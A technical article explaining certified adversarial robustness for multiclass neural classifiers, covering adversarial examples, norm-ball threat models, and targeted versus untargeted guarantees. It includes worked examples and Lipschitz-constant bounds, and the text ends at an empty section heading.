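# Certified adversarial robustness of multiclass classifiers: targeted and untargeted guarantees

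## Adversarial inputs, classifiers and certificates

Certified adversarial robustness is the area of machine learning concerned with proving that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's decision. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or a PDF file "malware". Modern classifiers are very accurate on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can often make them fail with changes too small for a person to see. Engineers can test a classifier against the alterations they know about, but these tests don't rule out failures under other alterations. A robustness certificate proves that no change up to a stated size will alter the decision for a given input.

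### Scores and decisions

Most of these classifiers are neural networks. The input x is a list of d numbers. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the format used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, d is 3,072 because each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network uses x to compute a score for each of the K classes. These scores, f_1(x) to f_K(x), are also called logits, and the classifier's answer y is the class with the largest score.

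The prediction depends only on which class has the highest score. If three classes have scores of 5.1, 4.6 and −2.0, the first wins, and it would still win with 4.7. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close either the gap of 0.5 between the first class and the second or the gap of 7.1 between the first and the third. Each gap is a pairwise margin, f_y − f_t, where y is the winning class and t is a rival, and most certificates work by showing that these margins stay above zero.

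### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier picks a wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found such inputs for deep image networks and named them "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hard-to-see changes to photographs of different things so that AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, labelled them all as ostriches.

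A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how cheaply an attacker can do this. Training a network means reducing a cost J, a measure of how wrong its answers are. The same calculus that tells the trainer how to adjust the network also tells the attacker, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the cost. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

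x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

With ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can record, this changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another large image network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong at ε = 0.25. A stronger network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift moves the score the same way and the total change is εmn. With 3,072 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the change is about 3.1, more than enough to overturn the lead of 0.5 in the example above. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel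 and typically move the score by about 0.06, so a classifier can withstand ordinary noise but fail under attack. In a control experiment in the same paper, training on randomly shifted digits left a network with an error rate of at least 86% under attack, while training on adversarial ones reduced it to 17.9%. The cancellation of random shifts explains this difference too.

### The attacker as a ball around the input

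A proof needs an exact statement of which changes the attacker may make. The usual choice is every x′ within a distance ε of x, and the two commonest ways of measuring distance, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* among a wider family, are these:

- the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance;
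- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number.

Mathematicians call the resulting set of inputs a ball, whatever its shape. With only two input numbers, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. An ℓ2 attacker has a single limit on the change to the whole image, and can spread that change across many pixels or concentrate it in a few. The same ε therefore allows much larger changes under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ ball with the common setting ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) has corners at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the centre.

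ε has to be small enough that the correct class does not change inside the ball. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, that an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so it makes no sense to expect the original class. The ball is also a fairly crude model of real attacks. A strip of black tape on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal, so it falls outside any small ℓ∞ ball, and a certificate for that ball does not cover it.

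### What an attack can show and what a certificate can show

A classifier is robust at x, for a given norm and ε, if it returns the same class y at every point of the ball of radius ε around x. An attacker may want any wrong class or one in particular, so guarantees come in untargeted and targeted forms. An attack is a search for a point in the ball where the class changes. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust at x, but finding none doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed such a point. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it invalid to infer robustness from a failed attack, and better-tuned attacks have broken many defences that once looked strong.

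Let r be the size of the smallest change that alters the decision at x. An attack gives an upper bound on r, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, an attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.9 shows that r is at most 0.9, while a certificate for ε = 0.4 shows that r is more than 0.4. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) draw this contrast in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, and add that a guarantee holds whether the change comes from a known attack, one that nobody has thought of yet, or a faulty sensor.

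Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, observe that one counterexample inside the ball refutes a certificate, whereas no single adversarial input refutes a statement such as "90% accuracy under attack", which already allows for failures. Such averages can also hide where a classifier is weakest. Jung and Szyller gave 1% of the training images a wrong label and trained a network with a standard defence. They then attacked the images on which it had learned the wrong label, trying to make it assign each one its true class. They succeeded with 91.1% of these images, against 36.8% for a conventional attack on ordinary images with the same ε. The two figures are not fully comparable, because a mislabelled image probably sits among neighbours with the true label, but the conventional figure did not reveal these weak points.

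### Sound and complete methods

A certifying method takes a network, an input and an ε, and returns "proved" or "not proved". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for an input at which the classifier is not robust. A program that always returns "not proved" is sound, so a useful method must also return "proved" often. Methods that rely on random sampling meet a slightly weaker requirement, in that they may wrongly certify an input with a small probability that the user fixes in advance, often 0.1%.

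A method is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or returns a counterexample. If an incomplete method fails to prove robustness, the classifier may be vulnerable at that input, or the method's estimates may be too loose. For ReLU networks, which are built from weighted sums and the function max(0, z), the verification problem is NP-complete, and the running time of complete methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Some complete methods work well in practice on networks of moderate size, but they are not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time on any particular network.

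### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of an input is a perturbation size up to which the stated guarantee is proven to hold for that input. It depends on the method as well as the network, so two methods can give radii of 0.1 and 0.4 for the same network and image. Both can be correct because each radius is only a lower bound on r.

Researchers summarize a classifier's robustness by fixing ε and reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that carry an untargeted guarantee at that ε. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack changes the answer on 250 of the 900, and a certifying method proves robustness for 480 of the remaining 650. The certified accuracy is 48%. The true robust accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust, is between 48% and 65%, because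 170 correctly classified images were neither successfully attacked nor certified.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certifiable networks. Certified accuracy therefore also requires the predicted label to be correct. A network that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can have a large certified radius around that prediction. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true class when the classifier is used, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

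Brau and colleagues also stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of its inputs, can be certified exactly, because a short formula gives the distance from any input to the nearest point where the decision changes. It can still be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits. When they attacked it with changes of up to ε = 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits. For a linear model, their one-step attack finds the worst change within that limit, so 99% is the exact worst-case error rate.

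The opposite case, a network that resists attacks but cannot be certified, causes more trouble in practice. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network as it learns and teaches it the right answers on the altered inputs. The best result Brau and colleagues cite for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, without a certificate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verifiers, the programs that search for proofs, fail to certify such networks in a reasonable time. Li and colleagues report that complete methods have certified high robustness for small networks with strong defences of this kind, while most incomplete methods could not. So at least part of the shortfall comes from the proof methods rather than the networks, though how much is unknown for large networks. Developers can instead train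 a network to be easier to certify, but it then does worse on ordinary inputs. De Palma reduced that loss by having the certifiable network imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one, but still describes the gap as "ever-present".

### From the first attacks to the first certified defences

Concern about hostile inputs began with spam, whose senders learned to reword messages until filters let them through. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) replaced this trial and error with a search that follows the classifier's gradient, and easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues independently found adversarial inputs for deep image networks. They recognized that if each layer of a network can magnify a change only slightly, then no adversarial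 input can exist close to the original, but the bounds on magnification they computed for real networks were far too large to provide a useful guarantee.

For some years, new attacks kept defeating defences, including early versions of adversarial training, and although adversarial training helped, no defence came with a guarantee. In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko published what they describe as the first formal guarantees specific to an individual input. They treated K classes from the start, comparing the predicted class with each of the others, but for neural networks they derived the bound only for those with a single hidden layer. Their method is one of a family based on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Given this constant and the predicted class's lead in score over the others, one can compute a radius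 around the input within which the prediction cannot change.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented an exhaustive search for ReLU networks that splits the problem into cases until it has settled each one. They also proved the hardness result for complete methods. In 2018, Wong and Kolter used bound propagation, which is fast but incomplete. It passes the whole ball through the network, computing at each layer an outer estimate that contains every reachable value. If the predicted class has the highest score throughout the final estimate, no input in the ball changes the prediction.

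Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter took a different approach in 2019 with randomized smoothing. They built a new, smoothed classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class the original classifier predicts most often. A small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. The method needs only the original classifier's predictions, so it could certify networks for ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, something well beyond the other methods of the time. However, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Each certificate also requires running the network many times.

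## Choosing between a guarantee against one class and against all

Ruling out every wrong class is a stronger guarantee than ruling out one. Most methods prove a third guarantee of intermediate strength, that the predicted class keeps a higher score than one particular rival.

### Three statements about the same ball

Let B be the set of valid inputs in the ball of radius ε around x. For images, valid usually means that pixels are between 0 and 1. A proof for the whole ball covers B too. Let y be the class the classifier predicts at x, and let t be any other class.

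- Untargeted guarantee: for every x′ in B and every t ≠ y, f_y(x′) > f_t(x′).
- Pairwise certificate for t: for every x′ in B, f_y(x′) > f_t(x′).
- Targeted guarantee for t: for every x′ in B there is a class k with f_k(x′) > f_t(x′).

The targeted guarantee requires some class k to score higher than the target class t at each perturbed input x′. This k need not be y and may change from one x′ to the next, so the guarantee rules out a prediction of t but doesn't determine which class is predicted. The pairwise certificate requires y itself to score higher than t at every x′.

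Untargeted robustness requires that there is one class with the highest score for every x′. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains this correctly beneath its formula, but the formula itself puts "for every" before "there is". It requires only that, for every x′, some class scores at least as high as all the others. Every classifier meets that condition, because some class always has the highest score.

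Verification programs usually work with the opposite of the guarantee. At VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for such programs, each task file describes a counterexample, and a program proves robustness by showing that no input fits the description, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain. The three statements then look like this:

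- Against the untargeted guarantee, a counterexample needs f_t ≥ f_y for at least one rival t.
- Against the pairwise certificate for t, it needs f_t ≥ f_y for that particular t.
- Against the targeted guarantee for t, it needs f_t ≥ f_k for every other class k at once.

One of the competition's benchmarks uses German road signs in 43 classes. An untargeted task in this benchmark joins 42 comparisons with "or". *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) shows the file for one such task, on an image in class 38. The file begins with the condition that class 0 scores at least as high as class 38. A targeted task would join 42 comparisons with "and". Far fewer inputs can satisfy all 42 comparisons than at least one, so the targeted guarantee holds more often.

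### Ties, and which class y is

All the definitions above use a strict inequality, so a tie counts against y. Hein and Andriushchenko and the road-sign file use the same convention. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses a more lenient version, which accepts a counterexample only if a rival scores strictly higher than y. The choice usually matters only at a single value of ε. If a margin falls steadily and reaches zero at distance 0.5, the strict version holds for every ε below 0.5, and the lenient version also holds at 0.5. However, a network that gives all classes the same score everywhere passes the lenient version for any label.

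Exact ties are rare when scores have many decimal places. They are more likely in networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, such as one in the road-sign benchmark, because these networks can produce whole-number scores. Near-ties are a problem for all networks because computers round numbers. Under the 2026 competition rules, a counterexample that misses the required scores by no more than 0.0001 earns its finder full points, but the organisers do not treat it as proof that a rival program's robustness claim was wrong.

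Authors also differ on whether y is the true class, as in Tjeng and colleagues, or the predicted class, as in Brau and colleagues. The two definitions agree when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, the true-class guarantee fails even without an attack, but the predicted-class guarantee may still hold. Here y is the predicted class, since that is what someone running the classifier can see.

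The targeted guarantee does not depend on the true label y, so it can be useful even on an input that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier labels a scan of a malignant tumour "unclear", a proof that it will not label any nearby input "benign" still protects the patient. Some definitions discard such cases. For example, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, set every certified radius to zero when the prediction is incorrect.

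### Splitting one problem into K − 1

The untargeted guarantee holds exactly when all K − 1 pairwise certificates hold. This follows from the definitions, because "for every x′ and every t" covers the same combinations as "for every t and every x′". One can therefore check the whole ball for one rival at a time.

The untargeted guarantee also holds exactly when all K − 1 targeted guarantees hold. If the untargeted guarantee holds, then y scores strictly higher than each t ≠ y at every x′ in B, so taking k = y gives the targeted guarantee for each t. Conversely, suppose all the targeted guarantees hold, and let x′ be any point in B. No t ≠ y can have the highest score at x′, even in a tie, because some class scores strictly higher than t. So y alone has the highest score, and f_y(x′) > f_t(x′) for every t ≠ y. Since x′ was arbitrary, the untargeted guarantee holds.

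The proof depends on treating ties as losses. If a targeted guarantee required only that t never win outright, two rivals could tie for first place ahead of y without violating either guarantee, even though y had lost. With only two classes, y has a single rival, and the three statements are identical when ties count as losses.

A guarantee that holds for one ε also holds for every smaller ε, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Each guarantee therefore has a radius up to which it is true. The equivalences carry over to these radii, so the untargeted radius is the smallest of the K − 1 pairwise radii and also the smallest of the K − 1 targeted radii. The same class attains both minima, because when the first class to reach y's score does so, no other class scores higher and the two are tied for the top score. The pairwise and targeted radii are therefore equal for that class,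 and they can differ only for classes with larger pairwise radii.

In practice a method computes lower bounds on these radii, one for each of the K − 1 wrong classes, and the smallest is a valid lower bound on the untargeted radius. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the matching procedure for attacks, where they attack towards each wrong class and keep the closest result. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they tried only 100 randomly chosen targets per image to save time. Skipping classes is acceptable in an attack because missing the closest one only loosens the upper bound on the untargeted radius, but a certificate that skips even one wrong class does not support an untargeted guarantee.

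The split turns a question about K scores into K − 1 questions, each about a single pairwise margin f_y − f_t. Each is a two-class problem, so two-class methods carry over if the margin has the properties they need. For example, the method in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) needs a convex function, which is easy to bound from below because it never falls below its tangents. Making every class's score convex would not guarantee a convex margin, since the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. The paper instead proposes making the score of one sensitive class convex and the scores of all other classes concave. Every margin of the sensitive class is then convex, and the smallest pairwise radius certifies that class against all others. This does not help certify the other classes.

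Sometimes one check can cover several rivals. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the range of scores each class can reach within B. If one rival's highest possible score is no greater than another's lowest, they drop the weaker rival, because it can outscore y only where the stronger one does too.

The targeted guarantee does not split in this way. A direct proof must show that at each x′ some other class beats t, and that class may differ from point to point. A pairwise certificate avoids this by always comparing t with y, but it may fail at inputs where t loses to a third class rather than to y.

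### An example with one input number

Take a classifier with three classes and a single input number x, starting at x = 0:

f_1 = 2, f_2 = 1 + 2x, f_3 = 3x − 0.5

At x = 0 the scores are 2, 1 and −0.5, so class 1 wins. Reducing x only widens its lead, so the attacker will increase x. Class 2 ties with class 1 when 1 + 2x = 2, at x = 0.5, and scores higher than class 1 beyond that. Class 3 ties with class 1 when 3x − 0.5 = 2, at x = 0.833, but class 2 already has a higher score there, 2.67. Class 3 ties with class 2 only when 3x − 0.5 = 1 + 2x, at x = 1.5.

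The untargeted radius is therefore 0.5. For class 3, the pairwise radius is 0.833 and the targeted radius is 1.5. At x = 1 the scores are 2, 3 and 2.5. Class 3 scores higher than class 1, which rules out a pairwise certificate for ε = 1, but it scores lower than class 2, and the targeted guarantee for class 3 still holds. At x = 0.7 the scores are 2, 2.4 and 1.6. Class 1 scores higher than class 3, as a pairwise certificate for ε = 0.7 guarantees, but the classifier now predicts class 2.

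If class 3 responds more strongly to the input, with f_3 = 10x − 0.5, the scores at x = 0 are the same as before and class 3 is still last. But its score now equals class 1's at x = 0.25, where class 2 has reached only 1.5. The class with the lowest score at x = 0 therefore sets the untargeted radius, which falls to 0.25. Class 2 still ties with class 1 at x = 0.5, but class 3 scores much higher there, and class 2 does not have the highest score at any x.

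| Radius | f_3 = 3x − 0.5 | f_3 = 10x − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, class 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Targeted, class 2 | 0.5 | no limit |
| Pairwise, class 3 | 0.833 | 0.25 |
| Targeted, class 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Untargeted | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Checking only the runner-up would give a radius of 0.5 in both cases, which is twice the true radius in the second. The distance to a rival class depends on its margin and on how fast that margin can shrink, but the scores at x give only the margin. Checking only the runner-up is safe if the method assumes the same maximum rate of change for every margin.

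In the first version of the example, class 2 stays ahead of class 3 until x = 1.5, so comparing class 3 with class 2 instead of class 1 proves the whole targeted radius. In general, t cannot be predicted anywhere in a ball if any one class stays ahead of it throughout the ball. A user who needs only a targeted guarantee can therefore compare t with every other class and keep the largest radius. This radius can still be smaller than the true targeted radius, because different classes may be ahead of t in different parts of the ball.

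Published "targeted" guarantees are often pairwise certificates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines a targeted attack as one that makes the classifier return t, which is what the targeted guarantee rules out. But its bound for such attacks uses only the margin between the predicted class and t. The bound is valid but conservative, and for class 3 in the first version of the example it can give at most 0.833, not 1.5.

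*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) defines "targeted ε-robustness" for an attacker who may alter only a chosen subset of the input features. It requires the lowest score that y can reach to exceed the highest that t can reach. The paper describes this as showing that the classification y persists, but that does not follow, because a third class may still outscore y, as the scores at x = 0.7 illustrate. The paper also mentions an optional condition that t's highest possible score exceed that of every remaining class. Adding this condition ensures that y beats every other class, which makes the guarantee untargeted for those features, but the paper's experiments did not use it.

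### Exact distances for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, one division gives the exact pairwise radius. The score of class k is f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of d weights, b_k is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the attacker adds a change δ to the input, the margin over t changes by (w_y − w_t) · δ. The most that a change of size ε can take off the margin is ε‖w_y − w_t‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm, a measure of the weights that depends on how one measures δ. Some δ always achieves this maximum, so the margin first reaches zero at exactly the distance

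d_t = (f_y(x) − f_t(x)) / ‖w_y − w_t‖\*

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, because the effects of an ℓ∞ attacker's shifts to all the input numbers add up. The untargeted radius is the smallest d_t, and Hein and Andriushchenko note that their general bound is exact in this case. In the one-number example, the formula gives 1/2 for class 2 and 2.5/3 or 2.5/10 for class 3.

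Which rival class is nearest can depend on the norm. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, and the score for class y is 1 higher than the score for each of two rivals. The weight difference w_y − w_t is (3, 4) for the first rival and (6, 0) for the second. Under ℓ2, the dual norms are 5 and 6, so the distances are 0.2 and 0.167 and the second rival is nearer. Under ℓ∞, the dual norms are 7 and 6, so the distances are 0.143 and 0.167 and the first rival is nearer. A list of the nearest rivals for one norm may therefore be wrong for another.

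*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the inputs for which a linear classifier returns y as a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. The untargeted ℓ2 radius is the distance from x to the closest face, and the smallest successful attack moves the input straight to that face and slightly past it. A rival class may have no face of its own. In the first version of the example, class 3's score equals class 1's at a point where class 2 already wins. The pairwise radius is the distance to that point, while the targeted radius is the distance to the region where class 3 wins. For a linear classifier, finding the targeted radius is a standard optimization problem with K − 1 inequality constraints, but it has no equally short formula. DeepFool extends the geometry to neural networks by replacing the network with a linear approximation at each step. Because the approximation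 can be wrong, this method provides an attack but not a certificate.

The formula allows changes that produce impossible images, with pixels darker than black or brighter than white. When inputs must stay between 0 and 1, it still gives a valid lower bound, but the true distance may be greater because once a pixel reaches its limit, the attacker has to change other pixels more. Hein and Andriushchenko show how to find the exact distance under these limits, one rival at a time. For ℓ∞, the method gradually increases the permitted change, tracks which pixels have hit a limit, and stops when the remaining movement closes the margin. Sorting the pixels by the order in which they hit their limits makes this fast even for large images. For some rivals, no valid image closes the margin, so the attacker cannot reach those classes at any ε.

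The same formula covers a linear classifier that follows a linear compression of the input, because the two steps combine into one set of weights. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use it to argue that a compression with many zero weights gives larger certified radii, since it reduces the dual norm in the denominator. This argument leaves out the margin, which compression also changes, so the radius grows only if the margin does not shrink by as large a factor as the dual norm.

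### Which threats call for which guarantee

The untargeted guarantee is right when any error does harm, when the attacker's aim is unknown, or when there is no attacker, as with a faulty camera, whose errors aren't aimed at a particular class. But a single harmless class close to the input can make the guarantee fail, even if the dangerous classes are far away.

A targeted guarantee is suitable when an attacker gains from only one outcome. Carlini and Wagner give the example of malware that its author alters until a detector accepts it as benign. Suppose the detector sorts files into "benign" and several families of malware. Mistaking one family for another may be a nuisance, but the system still blocks the file. A malicious file therefore mainly needs a guarantee that the detector will never label it "benign". Xin and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where classifying a malignant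 tumour as benign is much worse for the patient than the reverse. When several kinds of error matter to different degrees, a cost matrix can record how harmful each one is.

These guarantees apply at the original, unaltered input, which the developer has in a test set but the operator of a running system may never see. If the detector classifies a received file as benign, a targeted guarantee against "benign" cannot hold at that file, because the file is already in that class. The operator can use an untargeted guarantee instead. If every file within ε of the received one is also classified as benign, then so was the original, provided the attacker changed it by no more than ε. This means the alteration did not get a file accepted that the detector would otherwise have blocked, although the detector may still have misclassified the original.

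A guarantee against one class is enough only if the other misclassifications are low risk. Wang and colleagues give the example of a stop sign whose nearest wrong class is "no passing", which they rate as low risk, while the dangerous class, "60 kph", is further away. Because verification is computationally intensive, they argue for concentrating it on the dangerous class. But a car that mistakes a stop sign for a no-passing sign does not stop either. If the harm comes from failing to recognize the stop sign, every other class is dangerous and the guarantee must be untargeted. A guarantee against "60 kph" alone makes sense if other safeguards, such as a map of known junctions, would still make the car stop after the other misreadings.

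Some safety rules forbid certain outputs without specifying a correct one. *Reluplex* (2017) tests networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and one rule is that the network must never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation between the aircraft is large. The best advice may change across the large region of flight situations the rule covers, so there is no single y to guarantee. The rule therefore requires targeted guarantees against the strong turns. An untargeted guarantee would require the same advice throughout the region, which is a different and possibly undesirable requirement. The search for a proof ran out of time, which the paper attributes to the large input region and the particular network.

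## Certifying with a Lipschitz constant

For a linear classifier, the distance to a rival class is the margin divided by the fastest rate at which an attacker can reduce it. In a neural network this rate varies from one input to another, but an upper limit on it is enough for a certificate. If a change of size ε reduces a margin m by at most Cε, the margin stays positive for every ε below m/C. Calculating m/C takes almost no computation once the network has computed its scores, but finding a C that is both valid and small is hard.

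### One constant for all the scores

Suppose the whole list of scores f(x) has Lipschitz constant L, measured with the same ℓp norm on inputs and scores:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖_p ≤ L‖x′ − x‖_p

Let a change of size ε move the score of y by a and the score of t by b, so that the margin changes by a − b. This is a weighted sum of a and b with weights 1 and −1. Hölder's inequality bounds such a sum by the dual norm of the weights times the norm of the numbers:

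|a − b| ≤ ‖(1, −1)‖_q · ‖(a, b)‖_p ≤ 2^(1/q) · Lε

Here q is the dual exponent of p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The last step holds because a and b are only two entries in the list of score changes, and the norm of the full list is at most Lε. The predicted class therefore stays ahead of t whenever

ε < (f_y(x) − f_t(x)) / (2^(1/q) L)

Under ℓ2, q is 2 and the factor is √2. The limit Lε applies to the combined change in the two scores, √(a² + b²), where a is the fall in the score of y and b is the rise in the score of t. The margin shrinks most when the two changes are equal. Each score then moves by Lε/√2, and the margin loses √2·Lε. Under ℓ∞, q is 1 and the factor is 2, because the limit applies to each score separately, so the score of y can fall by Lε while that of t rises by Lε. With L = 1 and a margin of 1.2, the radius is 0.85 under ℓ2 and 0.6 under ℓ∞, although a real network would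 have a different L for each norm.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved the ℓ2 version, and *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof for general p. The denominator is the same for every other class, so the runner-up always has the smallest radius, and computing that one radius gives an untargeted guarantee.

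### A separate constant for each pair

The last layer of most classifiers is linear, and its weights are known exactly. Let h(x) be the output of all the layers below it, here called the body, and let L_h be the body's Lipschitz constant. The score of class k is w_k · h(x) + b_k, so the margin over t depends on h(x) only through the weight difference w_y − w_t. A change of size ε moves h(x) by at most L_h ε, which gives the pairwise radius

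r_t = (f_y(x) − f_t(x)) / (‖w_y − w_t‖\* L_h)

This is the formula for linear classifiers with the denominator multiplied by the body's Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues also state it for ℓ2 and use it in their experiments.

Suppose a network's body has Lipschitz constant 1 and outputs two numbers. The last layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). On a given input, the network predicts class 1, with a margin of 0.9 over class 2 and 1.6 over class 3.

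| Rival | Margin | Weight difference | Its ℓ2 norm | Pairwise radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 0.9 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.894 | 1.006 |
| Class 3 | 1.6 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.8 |

Class 3 sets the untargeted radius of 0.8, even though class 2 is the runner-up. The weights of class 3 point opposite to those of class 1, so any change that lowers one score raises the other equally. A program that used only class 2, dividing its margin by its pair constant, would report a radius of 1.006, and that certificate could be false.

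The formula with one constant for all scores avoids this error but certifies a much smaller radius. The three rows of the weight matrix together can stretch a change in h by a factor of at most 1.576, the matrix's largest singular value. The radius is therefore 0.9 / (√2 × 1.576), or about 0.40. Suppose that the body passes two input numbers through unchanged and that x = (0.8, −0.725). The scores are then 0.8, −0.1 and −0.8, which give the margins in the table. The network is now a linear classifier, so 0.8 is the exact distance to the nearest change of class, and the formula with one constant certifies only about half of that distance.

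Under ℓ2 the pairwise formula is never worse, because ‖w_y − w_t‖ cannot exceed √2 times the largest singular value. The two formulas give the same radius for every pair when the rows are orthonormal. Otherwise the pairwise formula usually gives a larger one. It also gives a separate radius for each rival. In the example, the network will not predict class 2 for any change smaller than 1.006, although the untargeted guarantee only covers changes up to 0.8.

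### Bounding the constant of the body

A body is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Under ℓ2, the constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, and the constant of ReLU is 1. Programs usually find the singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. If the iteration stops early, it gives a value below the true one, which is not a valid upper bound.

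The product is often far too large because it is calculated as if each layer received the change in the direction it stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected and convolutional networks, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*.

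Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on a small network for 28-by-28-pixel images. After conventional training, the median certified ℓ2 radius was 0.012, while the DeepFool attack needed a median change of 0.97. They split this 80-fold gap into three factors. By their estimate, the product bound was about 40 times the true constant over all inputs, which was only 1.13 times the constant near each image, and the remaining factor was 1.82. The last two figures are approximate because they come from the steepest slopes that a search could find, but the product bound clearly accounts for most of the gap.

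### Bounds that hold only near the input

A certificate for x needs a limit on the rate of change only inside the ball around x. Hein and Andriushchenko base their guarantee on this, and they bound the margin directly instead of the separate scores. The gradient of the margin at a point x′ is ∇f_y(x′) − ∇f_t(x′), and its dual norm is the fastest rate at which the margin can fall there. Adding up these rates along the straight line from x to x + δ limits the total loss, so y stays the winner for every change smaller than

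max over R > 0 of min { min over t ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_t(x)) / G_t(R), R }

where G_t(R) is the largest gradient norm of the margin over t within distance R of x. The bound on the gradient says nothing about points further away than R, so the certificate can't exceed R. A larger R raises this cap, but it also takes in steeper regions, which lowers the quotient. The best R balances the two.

For instance, suppose the margin is 1 − x² for a single input number x, and we start from x = 0. The true radius is 1. Within distance R the steepest slope is 2R, so the certified radius is the smaller of 1/(2R) and R. It is largest at R = 0.707, where it equals 0.707. A Lipschitz constant valid for all inputs up to distance 5 would be 10, which reduces the certified radius to 0.1.

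Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a good robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions, with sharp changes between them. A global constant reflects those sharp changes even for inputs far from them. Their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global bounds that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed. They also computed local bounds for kernel methods, which classify an input by comparing it with stored training examples. They limited their neural network bounds to one hidden layer because deeper networks require a separate calculation for almost every path through the network.

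The advantage of local bounds also depends on how the network is trained. The factor of 8 compares computed bounds, so it includes slack in the global calculation, whereas Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the constants themselves differ by only 13%. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Leino and colleagues that the global bound can certify as much as the local one if the network is trained for certification with the global bound. Most later work has taken this approach, using a global constant and changing the network so that the constant is small and the product bound is nearly exact.

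### Networks with constant 1

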